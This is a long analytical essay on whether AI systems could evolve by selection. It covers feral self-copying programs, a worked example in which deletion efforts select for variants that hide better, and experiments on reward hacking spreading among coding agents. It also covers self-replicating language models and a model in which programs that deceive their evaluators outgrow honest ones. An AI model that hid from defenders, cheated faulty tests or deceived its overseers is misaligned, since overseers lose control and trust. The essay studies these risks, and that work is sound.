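Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for skill for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers show that skill can increase without bringing a desire for power, but skill at chess is of no use outside chess. Developers of general agents select for planning, persuasion and the ability to work for long periods without help, all of which would also help a system evade control. A harmful goal, however acquired, would be more dangerous in a system with these abilities.

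Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a one per cent chance of revealing the problem. A service used a hundred million times a day would have about a hundred such failures daily. This is a strong reason to distrust breeders' tests, but it applies to any complex technology that people can judge only by its behaviour, whether or not it evolves.

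#### Selection for escape

Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and his co-authors expect attempts to control evolving AI to have the same effect unless they succeed completely. Suppose a million ordinary copies of a feral program are on the internet, and ten copies of a variant that hides better. Every month defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and 90 per cent of the variant, and each survivor is replaced by 20 copies.

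| Month | Ordinary copies | Copies that hide better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 20 | 200,020 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 80 | 8,080 |
| 5 | 320 | 320 | 640 |
| 6 | 64 | 640 | 704 |
| 10 | 0 | 10,240 | 10,240 |

Over five months the defenders remove almost everything except the variant they are bad at catching, so they only appear to be winning. They would win if they could also delete more than 95 per cent of that variant, because its survivors would then no longer replace the losses.

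Boudry agrees that attempts at eradication would select for resistance. He thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice, and he would ban self-replicating agents. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. In the example, the defenders would study the variant and improve their methods, perhaps with the help of obedient AI systems. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

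The record of computer viruses is encouraging, but programmers have had to write most of the improvements to them. A feral AI that could improve itself might adapt faster than people could respond, and the outcome would depend on whether the defenders' AI systems kept up. The comparison with parasites is weaker, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas an AI system needs computers and electricity, and would need people only while they ran the power stations.

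#### How near the danger is

In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when society could collapse, people should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This could justify precautions even if Boudry is right that the danger is remote, but it is no reason to think he is wrong. Although they call the threat "too grave to be left to intuition" in the reply's full title, they also cite the "converging 'intuition'" of Hendrycks and themselves as a cause for alarm.

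They had earlier warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been under selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under domestication. They replied that they meant people had known the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly.

Their most concrete evidence is that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but say it makes the move to an ecosystem possible.

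### Who controls AI reproduction today

Research on self-replication supports part of that claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that two studies from 2025 pointed in opposite directions. Neither showed an AI system that could keep replicating under realistic conditions without human help. In later tests, reported in Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), success rates rose from near zero to substantial levels between successive generations of leading models, and some copies made further copies.

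These tests show that some AI systems can reproduce, but not that a population of them has lasted outside human control or that heritable differences affect which copies survive.

The AI populations we can observe reproduce because people make new versions of them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, where developers publish altered versions of existing models. In one family, a language model from IBM had 18 children, of which five were fine-tuned (trained further) and the rest were quantised (altered to take up less memory). Only two of the 18 had descendants, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports about 3.02 million recorded links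 between parent and child models on the site as of July 2025.

If fine-tuned models differed from their parents only through random copying errors, two siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would have its own errors. Laufer and colleagues found instead that siblings were more alike than parent and child, so developers must tend to change models in similar ways. For example, the licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 recorded cases of inheritance, usually to a more permissive one. Models also tended to lose languages other than English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

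These changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. They fit the claim in *The Selfish Machine* that people direct the variation in AI systems. But Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions attached to models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, and a developer can change a licence by editing a line of text. The results provide little evidence about whether obedience or deceptiveness is becoming more common.

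The family trees are also relevant to the claim that borrowing makes AI lineages too tangled for ordinary selection. Laufer and colleagues found that developers combine two or more models into one much less often than they derive a new model from a single parent. However, the records leave out cases where a developer borrows a rival's idea without using the rival's model, so they may greatly undercount borrowing.

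### Traits that spread without reproduction

A breeder who controls every birth may still not control how a population behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents had instructions to report such problems and not to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

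Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Nobody marked any work as accepted. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent.

No agent had offspring, and training did not alter any of them during the experiments. The cheat itself was the replicator, since agents copied it from one another and copied it more when it carried a mark of approval. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so they were not copying text. This is an extreme case of the borrowing that Boudry and Friederich describe in technology, and it weakens their reassurance. They define domestication by control over reproduction, but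 here people controlled which agents existed and the forbidden behaviour spread anyway.

Selection by the people in charge also failed to stop the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked better and kept cheating in the networks to 12 per cent.

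However, the habit soon faded. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Behaviour that disappears so quickly cannot build up over generations. It might if agents kept permanent shared memories, or if developers trained new models on the old ones' work. Vaid leaves both possibilities open.

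### Signs that breeder selection has given way

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, joined the PNAS exchange a week after the reply to Boudry. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurements. Their test for any AI system is "Can this system become a lineage?"

They propose that assessors look for five properties:

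- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Something persists from one instance to the next, such as memories, instructions, tools or code.
- Some process creates variation, for example when the system rewrites or retrains itself.
- Rewards, market success or the avoidance of detection make some variants more successful than others.
- The system can act on the outside world, for instance through a web browser, rented computers or robots.

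The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth concerns whether the process could continue beyond its developers' reach. The cheats used by Vaid's agents varied in their success, but the agents could not copy themselves, so an assessment that tested only for self-copying would have missed them.

Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to record the descent of the agents' instructions, memories and tools as well as their models. They would also forbid releasing systems that acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and require developers to test in advance whether they can shut a system down. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sets out a similar scheme for measuring safety across lineages as well as in single versions, which can reveal changes too small to notice in a single update. If each update makes a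 system one per cent more likely to ignore an instruction, 70 updates will double the rate.

Passing these thresholds would show that open selection was possible. To show that it had begun, investigators would need to find unauthorised copies, establish that they differed in heritable ways, and observe that the differences affected which copies lasted. The number of copies would be a poor guide. In the table, the feral program's numbers fell for five months while the share of copies that hid well rose from one in 100,000 to a half.

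Hendrycks's argument raises the possibility of a less visible change, in which people still approve every new system but competition keeps them from refusing any. Firms' behaviour would be evidence of whether this has happened. Developers still have a breeder's power to choose if they often withdraw profitable systems for being unsafe and stay in business. But if developers who do this keep losing their customers to less careful rivals, human approval no longer affects which systems spread.

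## Does exact copying remove the variation that selection needs?

Breeders and natural environments can select only among variants that exist. New variants arise in living things partly because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. A computer can copy a file without mistakes and check the result, so digital beings might stop evolving for lack of new variants even if nobody controlled their reproduction. Unlike Ćirković's argument, this one doesn't depend on what the beings want. But programs have been evolving inside computers for more than thirty years, so anyone who expects digital evolution to stop has to explain why it would.

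### Programs that evolve

An early example is Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself. Once about 375 of these programs had filled most of the memory, the system began deleting programs to make room for new ones, usually starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

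If the copying had been exact, every program would have stayed the same. Ray therefore made Tierra flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contained an error. He also added a few other random faults.

Some of these errors produced parasites. A single flipped bit could make a program miscalculate where it ended, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions and left out its copying routine. The short program could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it. Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of these hosts, the parasite soon died out, though it could coexist indefinitely with the original ancestor. Later parasites got round the resistance, and other programs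 evolved that took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Ray had planned none of these adaptations. According to the University of Delaware magazine *Messenger*, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

Avida, a later system of the same kind, gives extra processing time to programs that perform logical operations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started 50 populations from an ancestor that could copy itself but not perform any logical operation. In 23 of the populations, programs evolved the hardest of nine operations, which compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. In the population the researchers studied most closely, this took 111 steps, each consisting of one to three mutations. Of these, 45 increased fitness,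 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. One of the harmful steps more than halved the program's fitness, but the operation would not have worked without it. Selection among programs can therefore build something complicated, although in Avida the experimenters decided what to reward.

Both systems began with a program that somebody had written to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began instead with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. In every round, a computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and then separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and the experimenters did not reward any behaviour. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that overwrote their partners with copies of themselves took over within 16,000 rounds.

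These runs included random mutations, but when the experimenters switched mutation off and fixed the order of the pairings in advance, replicators still took over in about half of the runs. The programs had produced new variants by rewriting each other. Ray had noticed that Tierra's population, once diverse enough, could also keep evolving without random bit flips, because parasites made inaccurate copies and moved pieces of code from one program to another. Error-free hardware is therefore not enough to prevent variation if programs can alter each other's code.

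A follow-up from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), qualifies the 2024 result. The team tested each program directly for the ability to copy itself, instead of waiting for a type to take over. In the original set-up, they had to test about 5 million programs to find the first replicator. They had to test 29 million when they generated programs completely at random, but only 450,000 when they made half of the bytes working instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but replicators need it to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite.

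Replicators do not appear in every programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language with only one instruction, and none arose after billions of executions, although replicators they wrote by hand quickly took over.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google experiment. The researchers divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each among 32 regions, each with its own formula for the programs to calculate. A program that got the right answers was up to about three times as likely to interact with another, but it could spread only if it could also copy itself. Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both calculate the formula and copy themselves.

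The first replicators to dominate used all 32 bytes for copying. They were later replaced by more compact replicators that needed only a few bytes, which left the rest of the program free for arithmetic. The change was faster when there were problems to solve, but it also happened without them, because the compact replicators were more likely to keep working after a mutation. When the experimenters built exact copying into the system and left mutation on, the populations solved more of the harder problems. Accurate copying can therefore help evolution as long as there is still a source of new variants.

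### The case for escape

Tierra and Avida evolved because their designers built errors into them. Ray wrote that without mutations at the start of a run there would be no evolution. Lenski and colleagues note that computer viruses do not mutate unless someone intervenes, because ordinary machines do not add such errors. Almost any random change to a program in ordinary machine code breaks it, so Ray had to design a language in which a mutant had a reasonable chance of working.

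Engineers could make copying errors rarer still by checking every copy. A computer could calculate a 256-bit string from the whole of an upload's file, repeat the calculation on each copy, and delete any copy whose string differs from the original's. With a suitable method of calculation, any accidental change to the file produces what is in effect a new random string, so a faulty copy has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of passing the check, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

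Even if the city made 10³⁰ copies and every one was faulty, the check would be expected to miss only 10³⁰ × 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ = 8.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of them. A trillion uploads, each making one copy a second, would need about 32 billion years to make 10³⁰ copies. DNA, by comparison, picks up roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation, or about 30 in a genome of three billion letters.

The calculation holds only if the check itself works. A fault in the checking software could let through many bad copies at once, but several computers could repeat the check independently. Escaping evolution is therefore technically easy if accidental copying errors are the only source of variation.

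Without new variants, selection gradually uses up the existing variation. In the upload city, where expansionists had twice the fitness of abstainers, the variance in fitness is 0.25 when half the residents are expansionists and about 0.01 when 99 per cent are. The Price equation makes the effect of selection proportional to this variance, so change slows and eventually stops. The residents would then all be expansionists, but they would not get any better at expanding.

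### Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative selection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues more generally that selection can be present but achieve very little. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. Metzger thought that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics were enough for selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied by asking how much pressure there would be.

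Complex adaptations need cumulative selection, in which one improvement spreads through a population and later ones build on it. This is slow. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, so organisms have to inherit it faithfully for at least that long. He lists what is needed for selection strong enough to produce complex adaptations:

- There are things that replicate.
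- Their characteristics vary substantially.
- The amount they reproduce also varies substantially.
- Some characteristics remain correlated with how much their owners reproduce.
- Descendants inherit these characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
- All of this continues for many rounds.

Corporations don't meet the conditions for natural selection, mainly because they don't reliably pass on their traits. Incompetent firms go bankrupt, so the firms we see are more competent than average, but a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, and its own spin-offs will resemble the original even less. Yudkowsky compares this to the stars. We are more likely to see long-lived stars than short-lived ones, but a star does not pass on its long life to new stars.

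Well-designed nanodevices, tiny machines that build copies of themselves, would fail to evolve for the opposite reason. They would inherit their instructions so accurately that they hardly varied. Yudkowsky endorses a suggestion from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole text when a device decrypts it, leaving a mutant with no usable instructions. In the comments on his post, one reader asked why a simple check for errors would not do. Another suggested that a machine whose check had broken might still work and build faulty offspring, while a machine whose decryption had broken could build nothing.

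Devices might also inherit faults that are not in the instructions. A robot arm that lacks one atom might build arms that lack the same atom. Yudkowsky imagines that such a fault lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The faulty type would need about 3,200 years, or about a hundred million doublings, to double its numbers relative to the normal type. But starting from one device, 266 doublings would produce more devices than there are atoms in the visible universe, so growth would have to stop long before the advantage made a noticeable difference.

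After that, selection could continue only if devices kept dying and being replaced. Yudkowsky thinks devices made of diamond might consume the whole Earth and then last, with hardly any replacement, until the Sun died. Uploads would be replaced much more often if they rented their hardware than if they owned it.

These conditions are needed to build complex adaptations, but selection can have large effects without building any. Another reader of the post imagined nanodevices with a switch that stops them from reproducing. A single mutation that broke the switch could let them multiply exponentially, even though nothing complex had evolved. The same reader pointed out that a rare type of space coloniser could come to dominate the frontier without changing.

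This objection is very strong for uploads. Their minds are complex from the start because they are copies of human minds, and some humans already want many descendants. Expansionists could take over the city simply by becoming a larger share of its population. Yudkowsky's conditions matter more for whether uploads would evolve abilities or drives that no human has had.

### Language models that reproduce

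*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) is the most direct test of exact copying in modern AI. A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the simplest way to reproduce the model is to copy the file that holds them. This takes little effort and produces an exact copy, so Hintze says that a model copied this way does not evolve. He tried three other methods, which can introduce errors.

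In the first, the model writes out a "genome", a text that is also a computer program. Running the program builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text. The new model sometimes gets a character wrong, and these errors are the mutations. The experiments ran in a sandbox that kept models from reaching the internet or copying each other's files.

An AI system wrote Hintze's first genome, which worked too well to be a useful test. About 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the errors he saw were fatal. He therefore deliberately made a poor replicator, in which only 5.5 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines that set properties such as the model's size and how fast it learned, so a mutation could change the model without destroying it.

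Hintze ran a population of 100 of these models. Each could use the same amount of computation, part for its own training and the rest for producing offspring. The next generation consisted of 100 of the offspring, drawn at random. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. After 16 generations, copying fidelity had risen to 92 per cent. By then, every working model carried the same two mutations, each disabling a pair of lines. One made the model slightly larger and the other made it learn faster, and both helped it memorise its genome.

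Accuracy spread without being rewarded directly, because models that copied themselves accurately left more working offspring. In an earlier run, Hintze had selected for speed of replication instead. A mutant that barely trained its offspring produced almost all of generation 17's offspring. None of them could replicate, so the population was extinct by generation 18.

The second method uses the model's weights as the genome. Each model writes a program that copies its weights and changes a few of them at random. Hintze scored the models on a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor made the right move half the time. At every mutation rate, the surviving models improved to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent, then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died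 out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them.

Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, two characters had changed in the copying program of nearly every working model, which made the computer ignore the instruction to alter the weights. This way of avoiding mutation evolved independently in each population. From then on the models copied themselves exactly, and Hintze describes these populations as frozen. When he ran further populations in which exact copies had zero fitness, all 80 died out.

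The frozen populations are the best evidence so far that a digital lineage could escape evolution without anyone intending it. Most random changes to a working program do harm, so a type that stops changing has more working offspring than its relatives. Selection then favours that type, even though it can no longer improve through selection. However, Hintze's populations did not compete with each other and the game never changed, so the frozen models did not have to compete with rivals that were still improving.

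The populations may have stalled more because of the kind of mutation than because of any general limit. The mutations affected all the weights alike, and most of those that had any effect damaged the model's ability to copy itself. In another experiment, Hintze used the text genome and confined most of the variation to the 64 letters that controlled play. That lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Parts of the genome that did not affect success decayed. In a separate lineage, the genome contained 100 general-knowledge questions and answers, and 26 of them had changed after 300 steps.

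Hintze's third method was teaching, which he tried with Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model. The parent generated text, and a new model learned from it. After training on two billion tokens (words or parts of words), the child could copy the genome well enough for most of its own offspring to work. But on seven standard tests, it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Making one child took two days on a rented professional chip or three on a good home graphics card. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, and he considers a large population of accurate copies infeasible for now. Teaching therefore supplies plenty of variation, but it takes days and produces a worse model, while copying the file would produce an identical one.

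### Why selection favours fewer mutations

Hintze's result fits earlier work with Avida. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found that populations adapted best over about 15,000 generations with about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the mutation rate itself could evolve, it settled far below that rate, whether it had started above or below it. In 50 contests, programs that copied themselves without mutation beat otherwise identical programs with the best long-term rate every time, in fewer than 40 generations.

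Selection favors exact copying because harmful mutations harm a lineage in every generation, while a useful one may take hundreds of generations to arrive. By then, the exact copiers have displaced the lineages that mutate.

The result was different when a better design was only a few mutations away. Clune and colleagues tested this in a simpler world, where the designs in between were worse. Both types started with the inferior design, much as they would after a change in conditions. The mutating type won 238 of 250 contests against exact copiers and lost two, with ten still undecided after 300 generations. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* also reports that mutation rates evolved to nearly the best long-term value when no wide gap separated good designs. In a model by Earl and Deem, summarised in *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary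 Model*, selection also favoured larger mutations when the environment shifted faster or further.

An exact copier is therefore safest in a stable world that it already suits. Tierra's original ancestor never got rid of the 45-instruction parasite, but its mutated descendants did. An unchanging lineage of uploads would have a similar weakness, since malicious software that worked against one copy would probably work against them all. The lineage could protect itself in other ways, such as improving its security, but then something outside the copied mind would have to keep changing.

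### Differences that exact copying leaves in place

Exact copying prevents errors from creating new differences, but it preserves the differences that already exist. Suppose all eight billion people alive today became uploads, and one of them copied itself so that its numbers doubled every month while everyone else's stayed the same. After 33 months, that person's copies would outnumber all the other uploads. One type out of eight billion would have become the majority through selection, without a single mutation. Exact copying would even help that type spread, because no error would remove the copies' desire to keep copying themselves.

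A 256-bit check would therefore not stop expansionists from replacing abstainers. It would only prevent any upload from becoming more prolific than the most prolific founder, even after a million years.

That limit holds only if the uploads never learn anything that affects how much they reproduce. A copy of a running mind includes whatever that mind has learned, and checking the copy against its parent doesn't remove any of it. To stop this inheritance, the city would have to check each new copy against the saved founder and discard whatever the parent had learned. Institutions designed for lock-in might do this with their officials, but a business that had to retrain every copy from the beginning would be at a serious disadvantage.

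Today's language models are closer to the frozen case, because using them does not normally change their weights. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on texts that the model had inherited and altered. He did not test this, and would call it Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution. Selection could still act on the changes, as it could on what uploads learn. This method would also avoid the main problem with teaching, since each copy would start with everything its parent had learned.

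People or uploads could also remove the checks on purpose. One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought competition would eventually lead someone to build devices without encryption, because an encrypted device has to keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt to disease or a new environment. The extra computation is a weak reason to remove a check on uploads, because a computer needs to run the check only once for each copy, but the inability to adapt is a better reason. Another comment mentioned computer viruses designed to encrypt their code and then alter it to avoid detection.

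Lineages that only switched off their checks would probably accumulate random damage, as Hintze's dying populations did, and exact copiers would usually beat them. Lineages that confined changes to the parts of a mind where a change might be useful, or that redesigned themselves deliberately, would be more dangerous competitors. If just one in a billion of a trillion uploads took either course, there would be a thousand changing lineages, and one success might be enough to start cumulative selection again.

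### An experiment that could settle the matter

Existing experiments don't test the most important case, in which exact copiers compete with lineages that can change in useful ways as conditions change. Researchers could test it in a sandbox like Hintze's, with small AI agents that must complete tasks to get the computing time they need to copy themselves. The software would check every copy. Some populations would start with identical agents and others with agents that differed. For half the populations of each kind, the tasks would stay the same, and for the other half they would change every few dozen generations.

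The researchers would also vary the rules for copying. In some populations, the check would be compulsory and each copy would start from the founder's saved state. In others, copies would inherit what their parents had learned, and agents could switch off the check or alter parts of themselves before reproducing.

Two measurements would show whether selection was acting and whether it was cumulative, which people often confuse. Selection was acting if the shares of the founding lineages changed more than chance would produce. To test whether it was cumulative, the researchers could restart saved copies of all the founders after a thousand generations and make them compete with the newest agents under the same conditions. If copying had stopped evolution, the newest agents would do no better than the best founder.

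With compulsory checks and no inherited learning, that result is almost certain, because each of the newest agents would be identical to a founder. The populations free to change would be the real test. If they kept their checks on, and frozen lineages competed successfully through repeated changes of task, exact copying would look like a stable way to escape cumulative evolution. If lineages that altered themselves kept displacing the frozen ones, exact copying would protect a population from cumulative evolution only while every member used it or somebody enforced it.

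## Does selection still matter when minds design their successors?

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and many do harm, but a mind that designs its successor can think through changes beforehand and reject the bad ones. This suggests that foresight would replace blind variation, and that natural selection would then give way to choice. Julian Huxley expected something like this to happen once humans began to remake themselves.

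Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected artificial organisms to evolve, but in a fundamentally different way from living ones, because their reproduction would be under at least partial conscious control. This would give their evolution a Lamarckian component and make it extremely fast.

### Where variants come from and which ones last

Suppose two residents of the upload city each spend a year designing a successor. One wants a successor that composes better music, and the other wants one that earns more money and spends it on copies of itself. Both succeed, and their successors design later generations with the same goals. All of this variation is deliberate, yet the second lineage will make up a growing share of the city.

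Designing successors changes where new variants come from, but something still has to determine how many successors each variant has. In the Price equation, the changes designers make to their successors belong to the transmission term, and differences in the number of successors belong to the selection term.

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) argues that human culture is different, because people alter what they learn in consistent directions. In one of his simulations, singers with complicated songs attract the most pupils, but pupils forget the difficult parts and fill in something more obvious. Songs become simpler each generation even though selection favours complicated ones. Design could outweigh selection in the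 same way if most designers kept making large enough changes to their successors in the same direction.

Perfect foresight might even make selection irrelevant. *Goedel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. If every designer had the same goal and could prove which design served it best, they would all build equally good successors, and selection would have no differences to act on.

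Designers with different goals would still build different successors, however good their proofs. A Gödel machine can change its goals only if the new ones are provably better according to the old ones, so it would usually keep its goals and its descendants would inherit them very accurately. This foresight protects a lineage's values from drifting, but it also provides the reliable heredity that selection between lineages requires.

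### Harris's tree of programs

Harris replaces random mutation with design in a mathematical model. He imagines an infinite tree in which each point is a program and its branches lead to the successors it might design. The probability of each branch depends on how the parent program works, and humans control fitness by allotting computing power. The process starts from one program and never returns to an earlier one, which is a reasonable assumption because the number of programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

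A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success in this model. Suppose design A has a fitness of 3, but all its successors have a fitness of 1. Design B and all its successors have a fitness of 2. Starting with one of each:

| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
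| 5 | 3 | 32 | 9% |

After five generations A's line has grown 3-fold and B's 32-fold. A was the better program, but B was better at designing successors.

Harris measures this with what he calls the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, the exponent g is the number that the s-th root of Z(s) approaches as s grows:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s)

This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation over the long run. For B it is 2. For A, the fifth root of 3 is 1.25 and the hundredth root is 1.01, so the exponent is 1. If every member of one group of lineages has a lower exponent than a rival lineage, and the group is finite, the group's share of the population falls towards zero. (Some lineages have no exponent, because their growth never settles down. Harris gives them an upper and a lower value instead.)

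A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. Harris illustrates this with a program of fitness 1 whose successors are equally likely to be half a point more or less fit. The next step changes fitness by a quarter of a point, the one after by an eighth, and so on. A lineage whose first step is downward falls to 0.5 and can never get above 1, while the lineage that always steps upward approaches 2. A bad redesign permanently lowers the limit on a lineage's fitness, and the descendants of any program that has made one eventually dwindle to a negligible share.

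Selection in this model therefore acts on how well programs design successors, as well as on how well they perform. It would also act on the goals they give those successors. If B's line multiplies because its members always build successors that seek more computing power, the habit of building such successors spreads too.

### Locked copies and deception

Harris proves that fitness need not rise even when intelligent programs design each generation. If every program has only one possible successor, there is nothing to select between, and each might be worse than the last. This could happen because a designer makes mistakes or has to pass through a worse design to reach a better one.

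Fitness converges on the highest value the programs can reach if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2, a tenth of its successors are locked copies, and the rest are failed redesigns with a fitness of 1, whose own successors do no better. Mean fitness drops from 2 to 1.1 in the first generation. But the locked copies double each generation while the failed redesigns only replace themselves. By the fifth generation the locked copies are the majority, and by the tenth they are 98 per cent of the population and mean fitness is back up to 1.98.

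In this example, selection makes up for bad design. Under the same conditions, locked copies also eventually take over a civilisation of designers almost completely, much as models that had stopped mutating took over Hintze's frozen populations. A few programs may go on improving their designs, but nearly all will have stopped.

The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A brilliant new program can then outgrow all the earlier locked copies and still give most of its successors a fitness of zero, and this can happen repeatedly.

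High fitness is good for humans only if humans reward the right things. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that programs inherit and improve the two independently, so both rise to their maximum under the locking condition. If capability can contribute up to 3 and deception up to 1, an honest program with maximum capability has a fitness of 3, and an equally capable program with maximum deception has a fitness of 4. If each leaves only copies of itself, the deceiver's line is about 18 times as large as the honest program's after ten generations, whether or not any program intends this.

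As with hidden disobedience, this depends on whether deception gives programs an advantage. Harris suggests using automatic tests with objective criteria instead of human judgement. Programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests, but there would be no selection specifically for fooling people. He also warns that average results are a poor guide to safety if one very bad program could cause a catastrophe.

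### How far today's designers can see ahead

Schmidhuber's requirement of proof is impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-modifying coding agents have to pass tests instead. The system chooses the next parents roughly in proportion to their scores, but gives less weight to agents that already have many children (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025).

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's own score predicts how good its descendants will be. They compared the scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents with the best result each parent's descendants eventually achieved, and found weak correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. An estimate that pooled test results from an agent's whole lineage did better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.87, even though they excluded the branch containing the best descendant to avoid counting the result being predicted.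 Some agents that scored well had unproductive descendants, which shows the difference between A and B in a real system.

Choosing parents by lineage helped a little. Wang and colleagues' method, which does this, and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started from an agent that solved 40 per cent of 60 programming tasks. Wang and colleagues' method raised that to 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. Wang and colleagues' method also needed less than half as much computing time.

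Predicting the effect of a single edit is hard too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to rank edits before running them. They tested 96 edits, fitted a simple formula to the results and used it to score new proposals. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Even so, with GPT-4o, agents chosen this way solved 87.0 per cent of new problems on one benchmark, compared with 84.2 per cent when the system used only the parent's score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

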